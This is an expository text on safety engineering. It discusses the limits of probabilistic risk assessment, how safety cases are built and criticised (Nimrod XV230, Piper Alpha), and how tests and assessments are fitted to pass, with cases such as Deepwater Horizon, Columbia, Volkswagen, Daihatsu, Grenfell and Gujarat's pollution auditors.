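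The invented plant illustrates his point about ranking. With the shared sensor, overfilling causes 6 releases per million years and cracks cause 10. A separate sensor for the shut-off would prevent 5 of these 16 releases, while a better valve would prevent about 1. If deliveries go wrong ten times as often as the analyst assumed, both reductions grow tenfold and the sensor is still the better purchase. Once the owner has fitted the sensor, cracks account for 10 of the remaining 11 releases. More protection against overfilling would then achieve very little, so the owner would have to consider the tank wall and the 40 tonnes behind it.

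But would a team have needed the numbers to find the shared sensor? A careful reviewer could have spotted it on the piping diagram. Rae and colleagues therefore separate three claims that people make for the method, and reach a different verdict on each:

- The total is accurate enough to support decisions, such as whether a plant meets a risk limit. They call this claim false, mainly because of the benchmark exercises.
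- Calculating risk improves safety by measurably more than similar work without numbers. They call this plausible but unsupported, because practitioners who believe it have had no control group to compare with.
- The calculation does some good. They accept that this is plausible, but consider it a weak defence of a technique that takes so much time and money.

"False" is too sweeping if it covers every number in an assessment, because operators can check their figures for common events, such as a pump failing to start, against maintenance records. The word is much harder to dispute when it describes the estimated total frequency of a rare disaster, which is the number regulators and neighbours usually want. The error can also make a plant look safer than it is, since analysts may choose values for uncertain inputs that let the result meet the target.

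Rae and colleagues do not recommend giving up the calculation. They think it probably helps people design safer systems when it is done well, and that regulators need some estimate of the size of a risk. Youngblood and Dezfuli also think complex, high-stakes systems are better off with an assessment than without one, but they consider only comparing the result with a threshold too simplistic.

They also point out that a low failure probability depends on somebody doing the necessary engineering work. If managers at the invented plant stop the yearly tests of the shut-off, the assessment on file will still give the old frequency.

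A reviewer can find some faults without redoing the calculation. Rae and colleagues suggest checking first that the report identifies its sources, methods and design version, since otherwise nobody can reconstruct what the analysts did. They then suggest looking for missing causes and for safeguards that do not work as the report assumes. In one assessment they describe, the analysts judged a hazard acceptable because of a safeguard and referred readers to another section for details. According to that section, which proposed no replacement, the project had abandoned the safeguard because of technical problems.

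## Arguing that a system is safe

The analysts who relied on an abandoned safeguard left a gap in their argument that readers could find only by reading another section. A good safety case makes such gaps easier to spot because it sets out every step from the evidence to the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe. Regulators in several industries require safety cases, and some AI developers have begun to write them.

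### A short case for an insulin pump

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) builds the top of a safety case for an insulin pump, starting with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use.

This claim is too vague to check, so Hawkins adds context. "The pump" means the model specified in a particular design document, and "routine use" means the use described in the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this British legal standard, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

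Next, Hawkins chooses the strategy of supporting the claim one hazard at a time, using the hazard log, the project's running list of hazards. The log has three entries: the patient's blood sugar could fall too low, it could rise too high, or the patient could get an infection from the pump. The claim therefore divides into three sub-claims, each that the risk from one hazard is ALARP. Engineers keep dividing sub-claims until they reach statements that evidence can support directly.

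Hawkins does not take the pump that far. This table continues his example with invented claims and evidence:

| Hazard | Claim about the pump | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar too low | It cannot deliver more than the prescribed dose, even if one part fails | Tests in which engineers make each part fail in turn |
| Blood sugar too high | An alarm sounds if insulin stops flowing | Tests with blocked tubes |
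| Infection | Every part that touches the patient is sterile | Laboratory tests on samples from each batch |

The tests in the second row show only that the alarm sounds, not that it would wake a sleeping patient. These arguments are based on the 1950s work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the reason for moving from evidence to a claim a "warrant". Here the warrant would have to be that somebody responds to the alarm. The table also contains no evidence that any of the risks is as low as reasonably practicable, which depends on what else the designers could have done.

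Hawkins recommends moving the qualifications of the people who ran the tests from this argument to a separate "confidence argument", because safety cases that mix the two tend to be rambling and make it hard to see how the designers dealt with each hazard.

Engineers often draw safety arguments as diagrams of linked boxes. Kelly (2003), who thought that safety cases often communicated their arguments poorly, promoted a method called Goal Structuring Notation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now sets out the notation's rules.

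### Piper Alpha

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. British regulators extended them to offshore oil after a fire destroyed the North Sea production platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen concluded that workers had started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its relief valve. Flammable liquid leaked from where the valve had been, and the vapour exploded.

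Cullen recommended that the operator of each installation submit a safety case. Wilkinson worked for the UK safety regulator's offshore division from 1991 to 2001 and helped develop the new system. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he summarises the reasoning that detailed rules alone would not have been enough, because their writers could never have kept up with changes in technology, and the rules would have held back new ideas, including ideas for improving safety. He adds that offshore installations range from floating drilling rigs to fixed steel platforms, and that even platforms of the same type usually differ in design. Rules that suit one installation may therefore fail to cover the dangers of another.

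A safety case requires the operator to work out the dangers of its own installation and convince the regulator that it has them under control. The podcast The Safety of Work describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the company. Cullen still wanted some fixed rules, and Britain and Australia both combine such rules with safety cases.

Cullen later warned of an "existing tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic" in his inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London (quoted in Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). A railway inspector told the inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors focused on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

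### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received a fire warning, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. They made their last radio call five minutes after the warning, and the aircraft exploded soon afterwards, killing all 14 people on board.

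Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the government, which published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the summary. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a duct that carried very hot air. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages by fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting a cooling system to it in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989.

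New regulations in 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case was produced between 2001 and 2005, when the oldest of these flaws was more than thirty years old. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems listed the danger of a fire around the duct as hazard H73, but did not assess it properly. When it handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately not told its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports, and the project team then rated H73 "tolerable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009),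 BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case essentially a paperwork exercise that "missed the key dangers". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But a clean record is good evidence only about a system that stays the same, and the Nimrod had acquired new equipment, grown old and, from the late 1990s, flown more intensively. The record was not clean either, since the fleet had suffered fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

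The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at their home base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He therefore recommended keeping safety cases but giving front-line staff a major role in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

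### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA, had broader objections. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to make that argument tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

Habli and colleagues at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases began, accept that this risk is credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that writing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. Wilkinson replies that British and Australian offshore regulators rigorously challenge every safety case for this reason, and that Leveson pays too little attention to their role.

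Leveson was not satisfied with this kind of answer. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that review will not solve the problem when engineers lack adequate methods for finding out whether a system meets its safety goals. She is right about the hardest goals, such as less than one software failure in a billion hours, because nobody can measure whether a system meets them. But the reviewers of the Nimrod's safety case could have noticed that H73 was still open just by reading the reports.

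It is also unclear whether safety cases produce more bias than other ways of getting approval. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another mailing-list discussion, saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. The contributor also knew of companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities. Bias may be a more general problem, since Boeing made its optimistic, unstated assumption about the 787 battery while seeking approval under ordinary aviation rules.

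Leveson's objection to late assurance is more relevant to inherently safer design. In *Nancy's White Papers*, she complains that people put a lot of effort into assuring that a system is safe after they have finished designing it. Habli and colleagues deny that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end. They cite researchers who wrote in 2000 that safety case work should be an integral part of system development. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance also says that a safety case should show that any tests and trials under way at the time are safe, which would be impossible if engineers waited until the design was finished.

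This shows that companies can write safety cases early, but not that they do. Four years after co-writing the reply to Leveson, Hawkins listed after-the-fact assurance as one of the main weaknesses of current practice. There are counterexamples, such as the refit equipment for naval submarines described in Cole's *The influence of the facility nuclear safety case on the design*. Leveson's objection is a fair criticism of how some companies use safety cases, and the Nimrod is an extreme example.

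For old systems, Haddon-Cave endorsed the advice of two York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that engineers should look for hazards that still lack adequate controls and decide which to deal with first, rather than try to reconstruct the safety case someone should have written decades earlier.

Leveson also objects that people may write arguments instead of doing the engineering. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. Habli and colleagues agree that the money for a safety case is likely to come out of other safety work, so they would ask whether the safety case does more good than the work it displaces.

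Preparing a safety case sometimes leads to engineering changes. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found that some British companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way until they had to prepare a safety case. The outcome probably depends on who writes it. An operator's own engineers may discover a problem in their plant that they can fix, but a consultant who has never visited the plant can only reorganize existing documents.

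### Offshore accident rates

Leveson also wrote that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that the published data for the North Sea did not support her. Without a source, it isn't clear what she was comparing the rates with. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any kind of regulation, so a high accident rate would not by itself show that safety cases had failed.

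The evidence from Wilkinson, who was defending a system he had helped to build, does not show that safety cases succeeded, either. Safety cases became compulsory offshore in the early 1990s, but his data begin in the late 1990s, so readers cannot use them to compare accidents before and after the change. He also warns that ordinary injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, because the two are not correlated.

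Leveson compared offshore oil with the US Navy's nuclear submarines. Wilkinson thought the comparison unhelpful because one organisation runs the submarines and has only a few classes of them, so detailed rules can cover the whole fleet. Offshore installations are run by many companies and vary much more. This is a good reason not to copy the navy's rules, but it doesn't show how well safety cases work.

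### Challenging a claim before building on it

Hawkins accepts much of the criticism and proposes a change in how engineers write safety cases. They write one level of the argument and then stop to list the serious ways in which it could be wrong. They deal with each of these challenges before writing the next level. For the first level of the insulin pump case, Hawkins gives five challenges:

| Challenge | Response |
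|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory | Show that qualified engineers wrote, reviewed and updated it |
| Users may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Users may not follow the guide | Train them, and have independent auditors check how they use the pump |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Show that the search for hazards was thorough, and give users a way to report new ones |
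| The pump's materials can cause allergic reactions, which the log omits | Add this hazard to the log and a fourth sub-claim to the argument |

Some challenges contradict a claim directly. If a part has failed, the claim that it cannot fail is false. Others show that the evidence does not support the claim. If engineers discover that they tested an older version of the pump, the claim may still be true, but the tests no longer support it. Hawkins wants engineers to keep a record even of challenges they have answered, so later readers can see which challenges they considered and why they rejected them.

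People outside the team then review the argument, ideally at several milestones while the design is still changing. Once patients are using the pump, its operators watch for evidence against the safety case, such as a new kind of failure. They may have to restrict or stop its use while engineers work out what the evidence means.

The method could produce a safer design by leading engineers to change the system itself in response to a challenge, but none of Hawkins's five responses changes the pump. The challenge about the allergy is the most likely to lead to such a change, since a team that thinks of it early enough can choose a different material. If the pumps are already on sale, the team may only add a warning to the user's guide.

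At the invented plant, engineers might claim that the risk from the 40-tonne tank is as low as reasonably practicable. The obvious objection is that a 4-tonne tank might be practicable. If nobody raises this until after start-up, the engineers will probably respond in writing that a new tank would cost too much, which may well be correct but doesn't reduce the hazard.

The method's weakness is that engineers start by challenging their own work. They may not see what they missed the first time, and a team with a deadline may prefer challenges that it can answer. Independent review should catch some of these problems. Hawkins has so far applied the method only to a simplified example, and says that it still needs to be tried on more complex systems and by other people.

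### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Habli and colleagues describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. The main study of whether they work, which NASA published in 2017, relied on earlier literature and on interviews about people's own experience. Other authors have described large projects that used safety cases successfully, but Habli and colleagues consider these accounts little more than detailed anecdotes.

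The Vectra review found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Opinions were mixed on whether safety cases improve safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered perceived benefits and drawbacks, so it is not direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

Hawkins treats Haddon-Cave's finding that a competent safety case would have saved the Nimrod as evidence that safety cases are crucial. Haddon-Cave knew the evidence well, but he was judging with hindsight what would have happened in a single case. A careful hazard analysis that wasn't called a safety case might also have led somebody to deal with hazard H73.

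Better evidence would be hard to collect because major accidents are rare and have many causes, and no company wants to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. Habli and colleagues suggest also looking at earlier effects, such as whether engineers come to understand their system better. They outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents specified in an existing software standard. Researchers would assess the engineers' understanding and then, over five years, count safety events caused by software.

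They thought one plausible result of the study was that a more rigorous argument would make very little difference for a familiar system, such as wheel brakes on a piloted airliner, but would reduce safety events for a new one, such as software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They had not carried out the study and expected it to be expensive.

Researchers have not shown whether most other safety activities work either, so the lack of evidence is not a reason to prefer the alternatives. Wilkinson makes a similar point about detailed rules, since relying on them requires believing that anyone who follows them will be safe.

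### Telling an early safety case from a late one

A bad safety case does not prove that a system is dangerous. As a contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* pointed out, some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for them is full of holes. It does mean that readers must look elsewhere for evidence. They can use the following checks to judge whether a safety case influenced the design or merely described it afterwards:

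- Compare the dates. If the invented plant's owner ordered the tank before anyone began the safety case, the safety case cannot have influenced the tank's size.
- Ask for a design change that resulted from the safety case, and find it in the drawings. If the team can point only to extra alarms and procedures, it probably started late.
- Follow the worst hazard from the top claim down to the evidence. Kelly warns about diagrams that claim engineers have dealt with every hazard and refer readers to the hazard log for proof. In BAE Systems' reports on the Nimrod, a reader who did this would have found H73 still open.
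- Look for challenges and rejected alternatives. If there are none, either nobody tried to prove the argument wrong or somebody removed the record.
- Watch for apologies. Kelly describes safety cases in which the authors admit that something does not work quite as intended and then explain why this is acceptable. Developers may write this way to avoid a redesign.
- Ask the people who run the system what the safety case tells them to do, and when somebody last changed it because of something they reported.

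## How an assessment is fitted to pass

People who assess a system often need it to pass. If the first result is bad, they can change the system or the assessment until the result improves. An assessment or a system is "fitted to the test" when someone has adjusted it to produce a passing result without making the system correspondingly safer.

Analysts can make an assessment pass by choosing the inputs to a calculation. Testers can repeat or reinterpret a test until the result is favourable, and manufacturers can build a product that does well in the test but worse elsewhere. Some of the cases below were frauds, but in others people seem to have believed the favourable result.

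### Inputs that meet the target

With its shared level sensor, the invented plant has an estimated 6 toxic releases from overfilling per million years. Suppose the company lowers its limit to 1. A separate sensor for the shut-off would bring the estimate down to about 1, but the plant would have to buy it and keep testing it. The consultant looks at the inputs again instead:

| Input | First figure | Revised figure | Reason the consultant might give |
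|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries that start to overfill the tank, per year | 0.1 | 0.05 | Drivers have had new training |
| Chance that the shared sensor is stuck | 0.005 | 0.002 | The manufacturer quotes a lower figure |
| Chance that the scrubber fails | 0.01 | 0.005 | It has passed its recent tests |

The alarm and the shut-off keep their old failure rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The new frequency is 0.05 × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.002) × 0.005, or 0.75 releases per million years, so the plant now passes with no change to its hardware.

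Each revision halves the result, so together they divide it by eight. Each is plausible, since nobody knows these figures to within a factor of two, but the consultant moved all three in the same direction. Doubling the three original figures would have given 44 releases per million years. An honest report would show both results and state that the calculation cannot show whether the plant meets a limit of 1.

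The revised figures also distort later decisions. They cut the estimated benefit of a separate sensor from 5 to 0.5 releases prevented per million years, so the plant has much less reason to buy one.

All of this can happen without the consultant intending it. Rae and colleagues cite research showing that the stated purpose of an assessment can affect its outcome, and they describe estimates being "pulled" towards the acceptable side of a target. Ordinary checking could cause this. An analyst who gets 6 rechecks the inputs, finds one that really is too high and corrects it, while an analyst who gets 0.75 sends off the report. Every correction may be justified, but nobody looks for the errors that made the plant seem too safe.

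### Fuel depots and reactors

After the Buncefield explosion, operators of British fuel depots used layer of protection analysis to decide how much overfill protection their tanks needed. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of these studies for the safety regulator, seven of them in detail. Analysts often took figures from an industry standard without showing that the figures suited the site. In many studies, they also failed to show that the safeguards were independent, and several safeguards seemed to share a level gauge or a controller, much like the invented plant's alarm and shut-off.

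Some analysts counted a depot's low staffing twice, first to assume that nobody was likely to be near the tank and again to reduce the chance of a death. One study multiplied its estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these factors cut the estimate tenfold, and Chambers and colleagues thought that neither belonged in the calculation. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its conclusion depended on an uncertain input, and it tested only one such input.

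Chambers and colleagues did not accuse anyone of choosing figures to get a result. Some of the figures were too cautious, and 11 of the 15 studies recommended better equipment, which is hard to explain if the analysts were trying to save their clients money. Inexperience and a lack of good data explain most of what the review found. But the same weaknesses would make it easy for an analyst who wanted a particular answer to reach it without being noticed.

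In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk from American nuclear power plants. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reviewed the study and found "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". Rae and colleagues quote this remark about biased inputs when they advise readers to question any estimate that is close to its target.

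In the original, however, the phrase explains why the study may have overstated the risk. Its analysts were supposed to estimate the risk realistically, but regulators' cautious assumptions had influenced their estimate. Lewis and colleagues also listed problems that may have made the risk look too low, including poor treatment of common-cause failures. They could not say whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty in its results. The review is good evidence that an institution's habits can shape the inputs to an assessment, but not that the reactor analysts chose inputs that made reactors look safer.

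Keith Miller, a retired safety engineer, objects to the purpose of such calculations more than to their inputs. After Piper Alpha, operators of British offshore platforms had to demonstrate that accidents would put the crew's emergency gathering points out of use no more than once in 1,000 years. In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, Miller (2022) recalls managing a team that developed models for this, using whatever data they could find and their own judgement where there was none.

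Then an explosion destroyed a water treatment building at an onshore plant where Miller was the lead safety engineer. Flammable liquid had got into the water system, and a heater ignited the vapour. The building stood outside the area modelled as dangerous. Looking back over his projects, Miller could not think of anything he had learned from the calculations. He had put his opinions into a model and then treated the output as confirmation of them.

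This is one engineer's experience, and others have found the same kind of calculation useful for ranking hazards. But Miller shows how people can fit a model to a target in good faith when they build it to demonstrate something they already believe.

### Repeating a test until it passes

Rerunning a failed test is sometimes right, because a gauge was broken or somebody had left a valve open. It becomes a problem when people look for such faults only after a bad result.

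Suppose a leaking seal has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If a crew will make up to four attempts and accept the first pass, a leaking seal gets through with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the crew require all four tests to pass, the probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which rule the crew used, and a reader who sees only the final pass cannot tell.

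On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, needed to know whether the cement in a well was keeping oil and gas out. They used a negative pressure test, which involves reducing the pressure in the drill pipe to zero and waiting. If the cement holds, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero.

According to Rae and Alexander, the crew could not bring the pressure all the way down on the first attempt, and it then rose. On the second and third attempts they reached zero, but the pressure rose again. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", in which fluid around the drill pipe was squeezing it. They then watched a different pipe, the kill line, where the pressure stayed low, and accepted that as a pass.

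The kill line test was a valid procedure specified in the drilling permit. But its result was meaningful only if the kill line and the drill pipe were at the same pressure, and the drill pipe was still at high pressure. The cement had not sealed the well. Gas and drilling fluid escaped, and the explosion that followed killed 11 people and sank the rig.

Staff had also blamed the laboratory tests on the cement when the first three of four showed that the mixture was unstable. The fourth was finished only after the cement was in the well.

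Rae and Alexander attribute the experienced crew's willingness to explain away three failed tests to their confidence beforehand. The rig had gone seven years without an accident that made anyone miss work, and the crew saw the test as a routine check. As an invented example, suppose the crew were 95% sure that the cement had sealed the well, that a sound well fails the test 5% of the time because the test is faulty, and that a leaking well fails it 90% of the time. After one failure, the chance of a leak is about 49%, so blaming the test is still reasonable. After three failures, it is 99.7%, and the crew's earlier confidence no longer justifies blaming the test.

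That last figure assumes that each time a sound well failed the test, the failure would have a separate cause. The assumption does not hold for the bladder effect, because that one explanation covered all three failures and would have covered a fourth. Such an explanation needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

### The foam that hit Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A large piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The original design requirements did not allow any debris to come off the tank, but NASA had seen foam come off the same part of it on four earlier flights.

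Before the previous shuttle flight, a NASA report gave a 99% probability that no foam would come off that area. The calculation left out several known losses and averaged the left side of the tank with the right. It also counted flights with no recorded loss as flights without a loss, although on many of them nobody had been able to see the area. These were choices of inputs, like the consultant's at the invented plant. Investigators later estimated the chance of losing the left-hand piece at 10% per flight, ten times what the report implied.

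While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage, and it predicted a dangerous amount. The team believed that Crater overestimated damage, so they reduced the estimate and judged the damage acceptable. They had good reason to distrust the model, because the foam strike was far outside the range of impacts for which it had been validated, and the engineer running it had used it only twice before. But a model used outside its range can be wrong in either direction, so these doubts made the estimate more uncertain without justifying a lower one.

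The team knew this and asked for images of the wing, but nobody passed the request on. Their doubts were gradually lost as the analysis went up to the mission's managers, who took it as confirmation that the damage did not matter. The investigation board found that managers had required engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, when they should have asked for proof that the shuttle was safe.

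Rae and Alexander classify the repeated pressure tests as "double dipping", the handling of Crater as changing the analysis, and the acceptance of the kill line result as moving the goalposts. They worked backwards from disasters, so they cannot say how often engineers dismiss an awkward result and turn out to be right. They also chose to exclude deliberate deception as an explanation by assuming that people had acted reasonably on their beliefs.

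### Cars with one strong side

A manufacturer can design a product around a test without changing the test or how its results are interpreted. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, introduced a crash test in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only a quarter of its front, on the driver's side. Many cars did badly because the barrier missed the main structures that absorb the force of a crash. By 2016, manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of them earned the top rating of "good".

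The IIHS then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that were rated good on the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating. In the Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure in 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's side.

The manufacturers had not broken any rules or lied. Strengthening the driver's side first makes some sense, because every moving car has a driver and many have no front passenger, and it gave drivers real protection. But a family choosing a car by its rating would probably have assumed that the rating applied to both front seats.

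### Volkswagen, Daihatsu and Grenfell

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. The Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

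Repeating the official test would never have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. The BMW showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road, so the difference between test and road conditions could not alone explain the Volkswagens' results.

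Staff at Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker that Toyota owns, altered cars for safety tests. In April 2023 the company admitted that, for a side-impact test, it had cut a notch into the door lining to stop it from breaking into sharp edges, though the cars it sold had no notch. That December an independent committee reported 174 further irregularities, the oldest from 1989. In some crash tests, a timer had set off the airbags, while the cars on sale relied on a sensor. The committee blamed very tight development schedules and pressure to pass the first time.

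Daihatsu said that when it checked the cars again, almost all met the legal standards. If so, most of the cheating hid no serious danger and mainly saved time. But nobody could have known that from the original tests. For example, when a timer set off the airbag, the test could not show whether the sensor would have done so.

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. It spread quickly up the outside of the building, mainly because the cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In its final report in 2024, the public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation.

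Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, failed a large-scale fire test in February 2014. For a second test that May, the company added fire-resisting boards to the wall near the temperature sensors. The wall passed, and Celotex's marketing did not mention the boards. Kingspan, which made the rest of the insulation, relied for years on a 2005 test of an earlier version of its product, although a later version had done badly in fire tests. Arconic, which made the panels, had test results showing that they burned much worse when folded into box-like "cassettes", as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic had concealed this from the market, but the company denies misleading anyone.

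### Telling fraud from optimisation

A reviewer can ask whether the company could have published the full details of the test without embarrassment. The makers of the small SUVs could have, since everyone knew which side the barrier would hit, but Celotex could not have published a drawing of its second test wall and still used the test to sell the insulation.

Until 2017, European carmakers measured fuel consumption in a laboratory test whose rules left them a lot of freedom. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Much of the increase in this gap came from carmakers using that freedom. Each carmaker could defend what it did, but the official figures became less informative for buyers every year.

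For safety, how much of an improvement carries over outside the test matters more than whether anyone cheated. Fraud usually means that little carries over, but Daihatsu's cars mostly passed when retested. The changes to the SUVs were honest but did almost nothing to protect some passengers, and a reviewer who looks only for dishonesty will miss cases like this.

### The case for designing to a test

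Manufacturers can reply that a test is supposed to change the product. If a car does badly in a crash test and its maker strengthens the frame, the test has served its purpose, even if the maker cared only about the rating.

There is good evidence for this from road deaths. The IIHS reported that drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For its side-impact test, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash. The figure for the newer driver's-side frontal test is about 12%, perhaps because crashes of that type make up a small part of all frontal crashes. The IIHS was judging its own tests, and careful drivers may choose well-rated cars. But it adjusted the side-impact comparison for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, and a 70% difference is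 too large for careful buyers alone to explain.

Manufacturers also responded when the test changed. The IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a good rating.

Crash tests work fairly well because they resemble real accidents. A car that protects a dummy in a collision with a barrier will probably protect a person in a similar collision. A calculated accident frequency is not tied to real accidents in this way. If the consultant at the hypothetical plant improves the number by revising three inputs, the neighbours are no safer. Designing to a test is therefore easiest to defend when the only practical way to pass is to make the product safer.

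### Results just under the limit

Rae and colleagues list results that exactly meet a target among the flaws a reviewer should look for. But a result just under the limit can also be genuine, because a company that pays to reduce a danger has little reason to go much further than the law requires.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found a way to tell the difference. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. They sent independent technicians to take the same measurements at the same places, usually within a few weeks. These were the results for particles in chimney smoke:

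| Reading | Auditors | Independent technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

If the factories had been keeping their emissions just below the limit, the technicians' readings would have clustered there too. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

Duflo and colleagues then tested a remedy on 473 factories. For a random half, the regulator assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The factories in this half also cut their emissions, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

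This is unusually strong evidence, because the factories were assigned at random and the researchers measured pollution as well as checking the paperwork. They introduced all the changes together, so they cannot tell which mattered most. The changes did not end false reporting. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the technicians' readings.

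A risk of one release per million years is much harder to recheck than chimney smoke, but a regulator can still recheck the inputs. At the invented plant, an inspector could arrive unannounced, trigger the shut-off and compare the maintenance records with the failure rates in the report. The regulator could also choose the analyst, or ask a second one to estimate the inputs without knowing the limit. Formal independence is not enough by itself, since the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off work without reading the reports.

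### Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

Before a test, a team should write down what result would count as a failure, how many attempts it will allow and what would justify discarding an attempt. On the Deepwater Horizon, the well would have failed its pressure test under a strict reading of the criteria. If someone later finds a real fault in the test, the team can repeat it, but should keep a record of the first result and the reason for rejecting it.

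Vague criteria are easy to interpret generously. One of the fuel depot studies gave a final accident frequency of 4.8 in 100,000 years and described this as approaching the broadly acceptable level, but never stated what that level was. Chambers and colleagues inferred that it might be about 1 in a million years, which would make the result 48 times too high.

Rules written in advance can also be wrong. A team on board the Deepwater Horizon could have examined the cement by another method, but they flew back to shore after managers followed a prepared decision tree that called for the pressure test alone. Rae and Alexander thought the tree was too general to account for conditions at that well. Rules written in advance should therefore set a minimum, and people on site should be free to add tests but not to drop them.

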